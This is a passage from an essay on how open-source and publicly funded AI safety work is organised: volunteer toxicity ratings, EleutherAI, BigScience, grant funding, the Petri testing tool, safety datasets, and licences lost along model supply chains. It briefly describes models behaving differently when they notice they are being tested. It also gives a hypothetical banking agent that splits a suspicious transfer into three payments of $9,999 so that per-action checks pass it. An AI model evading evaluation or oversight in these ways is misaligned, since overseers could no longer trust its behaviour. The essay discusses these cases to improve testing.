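The toxicity ratings from SpeakLeash's community show what local knowledge can contribute. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 1,500 volunteers gave more than 60,000 ratings to 6,885 Polish texts from social media and anonymised requests to language models. More than 25,000 ratings arrived in the first week. The team used the volunteers' ratings to train small filters that flag hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

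The volunteers often disagreed, and the team kept that disagreement in the training data. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the filter was trained to predict 66%, not the simple yes that a majority vote would have given. Slang and irony make many Polish texts ambiguous, and a school and a discussion forum may want to set different thresholds for what counts as hateful.

The team then ran its filters and several others on 3,000 real requests in Polish. About 78% of what the smaller Bielik filter flagged was harmful, compared with about 14% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a multilingual filter from Meta more than sixty times the size. A Polish filter the same size as the smaller Bielik one, trained partly on translated examples, reached about 32%, which suggests that material from real Polish users accounted for some of the difference.

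Each filter had its own definition of harm, and Wróbel and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap. A filter can also avoid false alarms by flagging less, but it then misses more harmful content. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, mostly about crime, the version that did best in the comparison caught only 56%. Success at filtering also does not show that volunteers could make a highly capable model trustworthy.

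### Plural standards and fragmented ones

Critics can reply that "plural" just means "fragmented". If every community writes its own rules, developers face incompatible standards, and a group that wants no limits can call that its standard too.

The reply is partly right, but people can share a tool or data without reaching the same verdict. Two developers can give gpt-oss-safeguard opposite policies and still use the same software, compare results and report the same faults. Users of the Polish data can start from the same percentages and choose different thresholds. Work becomes fragmented when groups keep their definitions private or record results in forms that nobody else can use. Most supporters of plural standards recognise this. Hugging Face asks for shared benchmarks, shared categories of risk and public registries of safeguards, and the Convening's participants proposed a central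 hub and standardised evaluations, but somebody still has to build these.

Letting communities set their own rules also suits some harms better than others. Communities can reasonably differ over vulgarity, but it is much harder to justify allowing help with making a biological weapon in one place and not in another. A model released under the laxest rules is also available everywhere.

Comparing filters fairly is expensive even when their differences are well documented. The Polish team had people judge the flagged texts separately under each filter's definition of harm. It could not afford to have them read the texts that no filter had flagged, so the comparison cannot show how much harmful material each filter missed.

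## The case for a paid core team with outside contributors

The third position draws on both of the others. Many contributors bring languages, ideas and fault reports that a small team would miss, but someone has to choose between their suggestions, repair what breaks and still be there the following year. Supporters would give those duties to a small salaried group, or paid core.

The argument for a paid core team starts with decisions that contributors can't make separately. The Polish volunteers could each rate texts for toxicity on their own, and their ratings could then be combined. But if half the contributors to a test suite want one scoring rule and half want another, somebody has to choose a single rule or create two versions that nobody will confuse. A salary also gives someone a reason to keep up maintenance after it stops earning them credit, and it gives users a person to complain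 to.

Some of this work has little to do with code. Masakhane, the network for African languages, had relied on volunteers to look after its members, but the volunteers left when their jobs or lives changed. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that Masakhane therefore decided to hire a community manager to handle mentoring and communications. It wanted to remain a community project and concluded that this required a paid post.

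### EleutherAI's two rules

EleutherAI governs its projects in two ways. Its staff control two widely used software libraries. GPT-NeoX trains large language models, and the LM Evaluation Harness scores models' answers on standard tests. Volunteers can propose changes to either, but an EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that "we are the decision makers". The developer explained that a mistake would affect many people, because dozens of users depend on the training library in production and thousands depend on the evaluation library. The staff want to keep the design consistent and avoid breaking what those users have built.

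Correcting a test can make its results misleading. For example, a volunteer might notice that a test marks a correct answer wrong whenever the model adds a full stop, and submit a fix. A model that scored 61 last year might then score 64, and anyone comparing the two scores would think the model had improved, when only the marking had changed. Someone must decide whether to keep the old rule alongside the new one, warn users, or leave the fault alone. That decision depends on who else relies on the test, which a volunteer submitting one correction is unlikely to know.

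Elsewhere the staff give up most of this control. Contributors organise their own projects in channels on EleutherAI's Discord server, and some also lead official projects. When people suggest a project that no employee has time to run, the staff may ask whether they would like to lead it.

So EleutherAI keeps control where an error would spread furthest, and leaves people free where a failed project would waste little more than its participants' time. As a result, a useful change to the libraries may have to wait for a small staff who are, in the developer's words, "bandwidth-constrained". This account also comes from the side that has control, and contributors might have described the refusals differently.

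### BigScience and the cost of agreement

BigScience, the workshop that produced the BLOOM language model, had a paid core, though it is usually described as a volunteer project. The organisers began with 200 to 300 personal invitations, some aimed at regions they were missing, such as South America, and then opened the project to anyone. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations joined working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and running the project.

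Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working on the project full time, or roughly one for every 22 to 83 volunteers. Only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the computing facility, and its chief scientific officer had the final decision, though volunteers could shape the project a good deal.

The EleutherAI developer was critical of how BigScience worked. It "was done by committee", the developer told Linåker and colleagues, and that took a great deal of work and time. When a decision has to guide dozens of people, the developer said, a committee ends up looking for compromise more than agreement.

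This is one person's impression, and it comes from an organisation that prefers staff control. BigScience did train and release its model. One officer at Hugging Face could have ended any dispute, but that authority saves time only if it is used early, and anyone running a project that depends on the goodwill of a thousand people has good reason to let them talk first. A paid core therefore does not seem to be enough. Volunteers probably also need to know beforehand which decisions are theirs.

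How much harm a compromise does depends on the subject. A value halfway between two technical settings may be worse than either. The people affected have a better claim to be heard on rules of use, such as the terms of BLOOM's licence, and a slow discussion of those may be worthwhile.

Aya, the multilingual project, had a narrower division of labour. The paid team, from the nonprofit arm of the startup Cohere, set the structure, pace and deadlines, while contributors chose how much to do and whether to lead. Even this arrangement took a lot of coordination. The team often held the same meeting in four time zones and had to recruit leaders for 101 languages who did not all use the same chat software.

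None of these cases proves that salaries made the projects succeed. Funders prefer projects that already look successful, so a paid team may be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

### Public institutions as the employer

A core team needs an employer, and whoever pays can influence what the team works on. Several arrangements exist or have been proposed, and some are much more developed than others.

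| Arrangement | Who pays | Delivered | Proposed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI institutions | Governments, plus donors of computing time | Some shared services for running and studying open models | Lasting public support for open models, with access for auditors |
| Bottom-up "big science" | Research groups and governments | Nothing yet | A shared research centre like CERN |
| The Alignment Project, a UK-led grant fund | Governments, companies and philanthropists | One round, worth about £27 million | Other academic grants, without a date |
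| Petri, a tool for testing model behaviour | Anthropic at first; funding since the transfer not announced | Three versions, and a transfer to a nonprofit | Independence from any AI developer |

Tan and colleagues propose a system they call public AI, in which governments would pay for the post-training and running of open models as well as their initial training. Publicly accountable bodies, such as national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, would host and maintain the models, and anyone could build on them. Companies would make commitments on openness, safety and community control, either voluntarily or because governments required them to.

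Parts of this exist. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open-weight models and lets researchers experiment on their internals remotely, so people who can't afford the chips to run a large model can still do interpretability research on one. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, uses donated computing from several countries to give people free access to public models, including Switzerland's Apertus. AI Singapore helped develop SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages in which safety is one of five parts.

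Plans for auditing are further off. AVERI, a new institute for AI verification, has proposed a scale of assurance. Level 1 is limited outside testing with restricted access, and Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Tan and colleagues think public funders could make Level 3 or 4 normal by demanding access in return for funding, but they say private audits mostly operate at Level 1 today.

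Much of the public support they describe has also come as computing time. France gave BigScience the use of its Jean Zay supercomputer, and a German centre gave LAION similar support. Such a grant covers a training run, but not a salary for someone to answer bug reports three years later. American national laboratories use GPT-NeoX and have given the project some support, though Tan and colleagues do not say whether any of it paid for salaries.

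They accept that public technology projects can be slow, badly managed and open to capture by private interests, but point to GPS, the internet, the Hubble Space Telescope and institutions such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These examples show that public bodies can build and run difficult things, but not how often they fail. Half of the paper's eight authors are affiliated with the Public AI Network, so the group is hardly neutral. They argue more convincingly that governments already spend money on AI, for instance when they buy products and services, and could spend it on terms that serve the public better.

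*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how AI safety research might be organised, is more ambitious and much less developed. "Big science" means research that needs shared equipment and many teams, with government support. The Manhattan Project was top-down, because a government chose a narrow goal and gathered people to meet it. CERN was bottom-up, because physicists needed a machine that none could afford alone, so they pooled resources and asked governments for the rest.

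The essay favours the second kind for AI safety, arguing that nobody yet knows which problem to solve and that a single official goal might be the wrong one. It proposes starting with small collaborations between basic scientists, applied researchers and policy specialists, which would link up until they were large enough to win government support. But it says academics are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines at present, and it names no budget or founding members.

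The essay also describes how, in the 1990s, American physicists in another field told Congress that the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, would take money from work with more immediate benefits. It credits their testimony with ending the project. This should worry supporters of a large shared centre for AI safety, which would have to compete for money with other scientists, some of whom would argue that AI is not science at all.

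### Profit from unpaid work

Companies could still profit from volunteers' work under public funding, and might profit more. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that if taxpayers covered the cost of running open models, Meta and other firms that build on them would gain, because more of the value would go to whoever sells the finished product.

They also describe a newer way companies benefit. Many volunteers now write software with AI coding agents, which are cheapest on a subscription that requires the company's own program. That program can record the volunteer's instructions, corrections and reasons for rejecting a result, which are valuable for training the next model. A volunteer who uses such an agent to improve a free safety tool may be giving the company data as well as the tool.

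It is less clear whether companies' use of unpaid work harms safety than whether it is fair. If a company uses a free test to fix a dangerous fault, its customers are better off, even if nobody paid whoever wrote it. Safety suffers later if contributors feel used and leave.

A paid core helps with upkeep, but it can make the unfairness more obvious, because a few people draw salaries while many others do related work for free. Masakhane's developer, who warned Linåker and colleagues against "extractive relationships", recommends asking contributors how they want to be recognised or compensated. Some will want money, while others may prefer mentoring or a model that works in their own language, which motivated many of Aya's contributors.

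### The Alignment Project and its funders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research by people outside the institute. The fund began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. The winners are in eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

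That averages about £450,000 a project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients also get computing time and advice from UK AISI's researchers. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers, among four chosen in Canada, received their funding through a Canadian safety programme.

The fund's paid core is unusual because UK AISI's staff choose and advise the separate teams that do the research. This arrangement is good for funding discovery, including expensive or theoretical work that a hobbyist could not take on. It does less for upkeep, because the recipients have no general duty to maintain other people's tools.

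This funding is also hard to plan around. In February, UK AISI said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it promised other academic grants at some point. The government still supports the institute itself. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from a trade association that had lobbied for more funding, lists another £120 million for UK AISI in the autumn Budget, but does not say how much of that, if any, will go to outside alignment researchers.

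Critics may also worry that funders will steer the research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total, and it develops the kind of system the research is meant to make safe. The company says its money does not influence which projects are funded, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It also says that outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. Governments, philanthropists and rival companies also contributed, which makes it harder for one donor to control the research.

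Funders can influence research even when they don't choose which proposals win. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* defines relevant work as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them. Shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's staff on their plans and budgets. This probably improved many proposals, but it may also have made them more alike. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* argues that AI companies' fellowships and access programmes can similarly encourage outsiders to work within the companies' existing frameworks.

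The projects that UK AISI has described are still fairly varied, and together they don't look like one company's research plan. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford team is trying to make training outcomes more predictable, using a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

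The same names recur, however. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, so his role is not evidence of favouritism, but it does suggest that the pool of experts is small and that projects independent of the companies can still have ties to one another.

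### Petri after Anthropic

Petri tests how a model behaves in situations where it might deceive, flatter or help with something harmful. A researcher describes a situation, and a second model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test by simulating the users and tools. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for signs of misalignment.

Anthropic released Petri as open source in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri suits a paid core team with outside contributors well, because people can write new test situations without changing the underlying program. Anthropic also found that Petri works best with specific, concrete instructions, since current models are not very good at inventing the broad outlines of a test.

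In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic's reason was neutrality. A company that tests its own models with its own tool invites suspicion, even if it is honest, and rivals may hesitate to rely on a tool that a competitor can change. A developer at the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that competing organisations had worked together through the library for a similar reason, since it was in no position to favour one of them.

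Petri 3.0, the new version that came with the transfer, separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adjust each on its own. It also works with Bloom, another of Anthropic's open-source tools, which examines a single behaviour in more depth. Control of Petri has changed, and Meridian Labs now develops it with UK AISI's red team, the group that looks for ways to make models misbehave. Petri's independence from Anthropic is harder to establish, because Anthropic announced the move without saying who would pay for the work or how many people would do it.

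If Anthropic still supplied most of the money or engineers for Petri, Meridian Labs would formally control the tool but could not maintain it without its donor. Anthropic has good reason to keep helping because it uses Petri on its own models, but its help would tend to favour the features it needs. UK AISI's involvement makes this less likely. Because the code is open, others with enough staff could continue from a copy if Meridian Labs stopped.

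A tool may need access from a developer as well as money. Models often notice that they are in a test, and may then behave differently. Dish, an addition to Petri, reduces this problem by testing a model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in actual use. An outsider who tests a closed product may not have either unless the company provides them. Even with secure funding and complete control of the code, Meridian Labs could still depend on AI developers for its most realistic tests.

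## How far safety tests, tools and ethical rules are scattered

A nonprofit is in charge of Petri, but most openly published safety tests come from separate research projects, and nobody is responsible for making them fit together. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) tried to count those for language models. They started with a list of 44 datasets, asked people on Twitter and Reddit what was missing, then followed the references in each dataset's paper to find more. By 17 December 2024 they had 144 text datasets, all free to download. They probably missed some, and the number must have grown since, because 59 of the 144 appeared in 2024, compared with nine in all the years up to 2020.

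Universities and nonprofits did most of this work. They produced 69 of the datasets without companies and another 45 with them, while companies produced 30 alone. The authors came from 156 organisations, of which 101 contributed to only one dataset. Many outsiders have written tests, as supporters of open development would expect, but these counts don't show whether anyone uses them.

### Many tests, few in use

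Röttger and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about the 50 highest-ranked language models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024, which came from 29 separate releases. Developers reported no safety results for 13 of these releases. For the other 16, they used only 14 open safety datasets in total, six of them just once. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, the most often, for eight releases.

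The figure of 14 out of 144 overstates the waste. Some of the 2024 datasets came out after the models did, and a dataset can be useful in research even if no developer cites it when launching a model. But late release can't fully explain the low figure. The five datasets that developers used most date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the collection is from 2023 or later.

All 29 releases came from companies, and 11 of the 16 that reported safety results relied at least partly on private tests. The developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3, all open-weight models, reported only private test results, so readers can't use the release documents to compare the three on a public safety test. Some of the fragmentation that people blame on volunteers therefore starts with companies that ignore shared tests or keep their own private.

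Collections of tests also share few safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues found 26 open safety datasets across nine popular collections, and 17 of them appeared in only one. TrustLLM, the broadest of the nine, tests for bias and obedience to harmful instructions, but not for flattery or knowledge of chemical weapons, which EleutherAI's evaluation library does cover. Some of this variety is sensible, because six of the collections measure general ability and only three are about safety. Still, a developer can report a good safety score from one collection while revealing little about the dangers another would have tested.

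The amount of duplicated work is harder to determine. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. Röttger and colleagues read this as a sign that the field is maturing. Reuse saves effort, but tests with different names may share questions, so passing two of them may be little more informative than passing one.

Meanwhile, other work is neglected. In the same collection, 113 datasets are only in English and ten are only in Chinese. Researchers designed 112 of the datasets only for testing, and just six consist of good conversations a model could learn from. Very few contain people's real exchanges with a chatbot. Many independent teams chose their own topics, and they mostly wrote their own questions in English.

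### The Columbia inventory

The Columbia Convening's working groups surveyed tools as well as datasets, which François and colleagues sorted by five kinds of risk and by stage of work, from collecting data to monitoring a system in use. Coverage is uneven. For harmful content in general, they list eight testing tools, one of which bundles 35 benchmarks. For bias, they list datasets and some tests, but nothing for training a model, filtering its answers or monitoring it afterwards.

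| Area | What developers can already get | What the inventory found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Many tests and filters | A common standard, and tests that go beyond one question and one answer |
| Child safety | Tools that recognise known abuse images | An open test of a model's behaviour, and detection of new or synthetic images |
| Privacy | Tools that find and remove personal details | A benchmark for comparing models |
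| Attacks on a model's safeguards | Collections of hostile prompts | Prompts in other languages, and defences ready for everyday use |
| Images, audio and video | A few filters | Safety benchmarks that combine text with other media |

Better coordination wouldn't fill all of these gaps. The law restricts who may possess images of child abuse, so volunteers can't simply assemble a dataset of them, and using existing recognition tools often requires permission from the companies that run them. The lack of a privacy benchmark seems more like neglect, since people could make one from invented names and addresses.

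AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, create a different difficulty because they can combine harmless abilities to do harm. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can check balances, prepare payments and schedule them. Together, these abilities would let it replace one suspicious transfer of $30,000 with three of $9,999 in the middle of the night. A test that judges one action at a time would pass all three transfers. The inventory mentions tests for agents, including AgentHarm, which has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, but an agent that refuses openly malicious requests may still not notice when harmless steps add up to a harmful plan. The inventory dates from November 2024, with an update in April 2025, and its coverage of agents is probably the most outdated part because agents have become far more capable since.

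The people affected by AI systems are also largely absent from testing them. Existing lists of harms tend to focus on direct users, which can leave out people such as a patient whose hospital uses a faulty transcription tool. François and colleagues also point out that a leaderboard based on public votes reflects the tastes of the people who vote. They suggest giving more weight to under-represented voters, letting communities write examples of good answers, and having volunteers review reports of harm. It is uncertain how to attract those volunteers. They cite research on blood donation that found paying people can reduce participation.

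A 2024 survey of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, shows how developers view the same tools. Spisak, Greco and colleagues describe it as a survey of 100 members but count 110 responses in the results. About half came from larger businesses. Respondents rated their concern about safety at around 8 out of 10, mostly for legal and regulatory reasons, and said they still did not trust the available benchmarks. Their top request was better safety evaluations, ahead of automated red-teaming and better filters.

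The survey results came with a list of roughly two dozen open safety projects, so respondents had plenty of tools available. One project, BenchBench, checks whether benchmarks agree with one another. But Spisak and colleagues do not explain what caused the distrust, and their survey is not fully independent of the Convening's findings. Spisak, who works at Meta, contributed to both, and François and colleagues credit the AI Alliance with identifying some of the problems they describe, which include duplicated tools that don't work together.

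### Two filters and one set of answers

Of the 20 content filters the inventory compares, it lists 13 as English-only and just one as accepting images. The filters also sort harm differently. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 13 categories, including hate, privacy, elections and intellectual property. Google's ShieldGemma has four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment.

Suppose a developer runs both filters on 100 chatbot answers, and each filter applies its own list of categories without error.

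| Invented answers | Number | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a religious group | 4 | Flags 4 | Flags 4 |
| Long passages copied from a novel | 3 | Flags 3 | No category |
| False voting dates | 2 | Flags 2 | No category |
| Bullying insults with no group involved | 3 | No category | Flags 3 |
| Harmless answers | 88 | Flags 0 | Flags 0 |
| Total | 100 | 9 | 7 |

Llama Guard gives the chatbot a failure rate of 9% and ShieldGemma gives it 7%, but only four answers count as failures under both. If one company reported the Llama Guard rate and another reported the ShieldGemma rate, the second company's chatbot would look safer, even if both companies were selling the same one.

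Researchers can convert one set of results into the other in only one direction, at best. They could merge Llama Guard's categories for violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons into something like ShieldGemma's "dangerous content". To go the other way, they would have to reread every dangerous answer to decide which of the three categories it belonged to. François and colleagues say that datasets with different categories often need new labels before they can be combined, and that this can be expensive. That expense makes it hard to combine many small datasets into a large one.

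Somebody else could run both filters on both sets if the two companies published the answers along with the verdicts, but the tests are private.

### BigScience's rule against harassment

Rules of use can be scattered too. Ordinary open-source licences set only mild conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice, while those with behavioural-use clauses also restrict what users may do. For example, the licence that BigScience wrote for its models forbids people to use them "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" (quoted in McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*).

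The same paper compares this clause with the rules for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Meta forbids users from taking part in, promoting or assisting harassment, threats and bullying. Google forbids generating content that encourages hatred or helps someone to bully others. The three would cover mostly the same behaviour, but BigScience's ban on disparaging people, read literally, might also cover a cruel book review, which the other two probably would not.

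Developers also write their own rules, and the wording of these rules is more fragmented than their aims. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that let people build a licence from ten compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, all sharing the ten compulsory clauses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) also found that almost all the licences it examined cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

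Behavioural-use licences were rare until BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion made them familiar. In September 2022 one of the main types, OpenRAIL, covered 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). In October 2023 data from Osborne and colleagues, behavioural-use licences covered 8% of models, or about 29,000. McDuff and colleagues found them on 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models in 2025, or about 79,000. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, used a broader category and counted nearly 115,000. The number has clearly grown, but the two later counts come to only about 5% and 7% of all models, so these licences have not kept up with the growth of the site.

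Enforcing the rules is difficult even when everyone can read them. Software can detect that a program's code loads a particular model, but McDuff and colleagues point out that this doesn't reveal what people do with the program. A large company might be able to investigate that, but a university group seldom could. McDuff's team suggests putting hidden marks in a model's output and creating a public place for complaints.

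A rule can still be useful to a platform. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face's staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in their public decision. They could do that only because the project had a licence with such a rule and they could connect the model to the project.

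### From dataset to application

Restrictions on data and models can be lost as a model is passed on, as in this hypothetical case. A developer trains a model on text whose owners forbid commercial use, then releases it under BigScience's terms. A hobbyist trains the model further on comedy scripts and releases the new version under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A company sees the MIT label and uses that version to build an app that writes insults on request. The hobbyist probably had no right to remove BigScience's rule, but the company doesn't know the rule exists.

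Two groups have measured how often licences change or conflict along such chains. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared models with their derivatives on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues traced datasets into models, and models into software on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. To trace models into software, they chose 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and kept the 136,375 software projects that loaded one of them, excluding those that only mentioned a model in a comment.

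| Step | Links examined | What the researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | Licences that conflict | 17.5% |
| Model to derivative model | 320,065 | A licence that differs from the original's | 15.0% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | Licences that conflict | 35.5% |

Most of the losses are in restrictive licences. Models kept only 20.7% of the non-commercial terms on the datasets used to train them. At the last step, 0.4% of the licences with use restrictions were kept, compared with 91.9% of the permissive ones.

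The 35.5% rate depends on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's table of compatible licences to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%, and a table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. Most of the difference comes from models with use restrictions going into applications with permissive licences, which accounts for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Leaving those out would reduce the rate to about 5%.

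It is doubtful that all 109,214 break the rules. Jewitt and colleagues found that licences with use restrictions commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if its own code has another licence. However, a program may contain only the model's name and fetch the model from Hugging Face when it runs, in which case its author has arguably not passed the model on. A count of licence labels doesn't show whether a program includes the model or fetches it. Either way, nothing in the app tells its users about the rule.

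Derivative models are a clearer case, because whoever makes one publishes a changed copy. Laufer and colleagues found that about 85% of the derivatives they examined kept the original model's licence. If that rate held at every step, a licence would survive four generations of derivatives about 52% of the time. A behavioural-use clause would probably survive less often, because most licence changes are from restrictive licences to looser ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to give every recipient a copy of its terms, yet Gemma derivatives that change the licence most often use Apache or MIT.

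*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that developers drop ethical rules because they dislike them. It examines supply chains in which the dataset, model and application all had permissive licences, which required only that developers include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Developers had no unwelcome restrictions to escape, yet 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Where a model did come with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice.

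The applications did much better with their own licences, as 74.2% had both a licence text and a copyright notice. GitHub's programmers evidently know how to maintain a licence file, but they don't seem to treat models as having one. This suggests that many ethical clauses are lost through habit rather than a decision about ethics.

People can also remove a model's safety training, deliberately or by accident, when they modify it.

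### Warnings that get copied or left blank

If a rule gets lost, a warning might still help, and the usual place for one is the model card, the page of documentation that accompanies a model. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse. It found such sections in 64,116 cards, or 14%, but 52,983 of those contained only the default template's unanswered request for information about risks. Excluding these and the cards that merely referred readers elsewhere left 9,668, or about 2% of all the cards. This is close to the 2.2% that the 2024 study of responsible AI on Hugging Face found using a different method.

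Many of the remaining warnings were copies, and only 2,672 cards had a risk section with its own text. A compressed version of a model probably has most of the original's faults, so repeating the original's warning is right. But a copied warning becomes misleading when further training has changed how the model behaves.

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of model cards with original text about risks rose from 322 to 2,672. But the total number of cards grew faster, so the share with such text fell from 1% to about 0.6%. Users may be better off than this suggests, because the models with original warnings averaged more than 118,000 downloads each, while most models on the site have hardly any.

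Laufer and colleagues found that the model cards of derivative models were about half as long as the originals', and that about 30% contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Software that writes the card saves developers time and guarantees that some card exists, but it can't detect that the new version has started giving bad medical advice. A developer might notice, but developers who took part in the research for *RiskRAG* (2025), a tool that drafts risk sections, said they usually concentrated on technical details and often overlooked risks.

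The warnings that developers write leave out some of the most common dangers. Rao and colleagues compared these warnings with risks collected from academic papers and with 869 reported incidents. Although the warnings came from thousands of independent developers, they covered a narrow range of risks, mostly bias and technical failures. Academics were more concerned with risks to society as a whole. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the incident reports.

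### What deepfake developers thought

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed developers of an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or images, often of real people. These developers may have had particular reason to set rules, because they knew that others used such software for false information and for sexual videos of people who had not consented.

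They gave several reasons why this was not their responsibility, which the technologist Coraline Ada Ehmke sorts into four arguments. The first appeals to "freedom zero", the principle that anyone may run free software for any purpose, and the second appeals to openness itself. The third is that technology is only a tool, like a hammer, which people can use well or badly. The fourth is that deepfakes were inevitable.

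The first argument is the hardest to answer from within open source. As Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) points out, giving up control over what others do with the code is more or less the purpose of an open-source licence. The inevitability argument is weaker, because even if somebody would have built the software eventually, making it easier to use can make the harm happen sooner and let more people cause it.

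Some developers did want limits, but *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) summarises the interviews as showing that strict rules can lead to uncontrolled copies of a project. If maintainers ban sexual deepfakes and expel anyone who asks for help with them, the people they expel can copy the code and start a new community without the ban. The original project is cleaner, but its maintainers have lost whatever influence they had over the users most likely to hurt someone. A milder rule might keep those users where others can argue with them, or it might just make them comfortable, and the interviews don't show which.

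Open development may still be good at catching harms that come from how people build software. In Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, a podcast interview, Widder distinguished these from harms that come from how others use the software. Anyone can inspect open code for faults, so the first kind gets more scrutiny. Open source reduces accountability for the second kind, because the developer neither knows nor controls the user. This distinction fits the evidence on tests and licences fairly well, since outsiders have written many tests of models, while rules about use are gradually lost as a model is passed on.

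These developers' views may not be typical, because they all built one kind of software with an obvious potential for abuse and had more reason to defend their work than someone who builds a translation model.

### Rules that differ and rules that disappear

Supporters of plural standards could accept most of these figures and still deny that they show a problem. Communities have different needs, so we should expect their rules to differ. Smith and colleagues found that even their workshop participants, who all cared about responsible AI, disagreed on whether openness should be compulsory or conditional, so no single set of rules would have satisfied them all.

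This is a good defence of rules that somebody chose. When a user of McDuff and colleagues' website adds a clause against spreading disinformation and leaves out one about warfare, the licence records that choice. Other people can read it, disagree with it or pick a different model.

Local needs don't justify losing a rule because someone left a form on its default setting. Laufer and colleagues found that about 84% of licence changes fit a single ordering, running broadly from restrictive licences to looser ones. They chose the ordering that fitted best, which inflates the figure, but they say random changes would have fitted only about half the time. If the changes mostly reflected local needs, we would expect some communities to tighten the terms and others to relax them. The languages that models support also shifted towards English, which is odd if the changes are supposed to serve local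 communities.

Licence changes could also lean in the same direction because developers share a preference. Many believe that software should be free for any use, and may choose a permissive licence for that reason. None of these audits collected people's reasons for changing a licence, so we don't know what proportion did it on purpose. The missing copyright notices are the best evidence that much of it is neglect, since someone who believes in open source has no obvious reason to leave them out.

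Unnoticed losses do the most damage to the variety of local rules that pluralists want to protect. For example, speakers of a minority language might publish recordings of their elders and forbid commercial use, a rule made by the people it concerns. If a developer then trains a speech model on the recordings and labels it "MIT", a company in another country can sell the model without knowing that the community objected. In the data from Jewitt and colleagues, roughly four in five non-commercial terms disappeared at that first step, from dataset to model.

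Some of these losses would be easy to prevent. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that reads the licences of everything an application depends on and suggests one compatible with them all. It found a workable licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. It can't help with the speech model, because that conflict began with the training data, and changing the app's licence would not supply the permission the community had refused.

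## Whether volunteers stay: EleutherAI from 2020 to 2026

Routine jobs such as keeping a licence with a model, updating a test and answering a complaint need somebody who is still around to do them. EleutherAI is the best-documented example for judging whether unpaid people stay. It began as an online chat group with no paid staff, many of its members cared about alignment, and they have written frankly about what went wrong.

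EleutherAI is also a favourable test of whether volunteers can sustain alignment research. In *EleutherAI* (2022), Phang, Bradley and colleagues compared the group with BigScience, LAION and others, and saw little or no focus on technical alignment elsewhere. If volunteers couldn't keep alignment work going there, they would probably find it harder in most other open projects.

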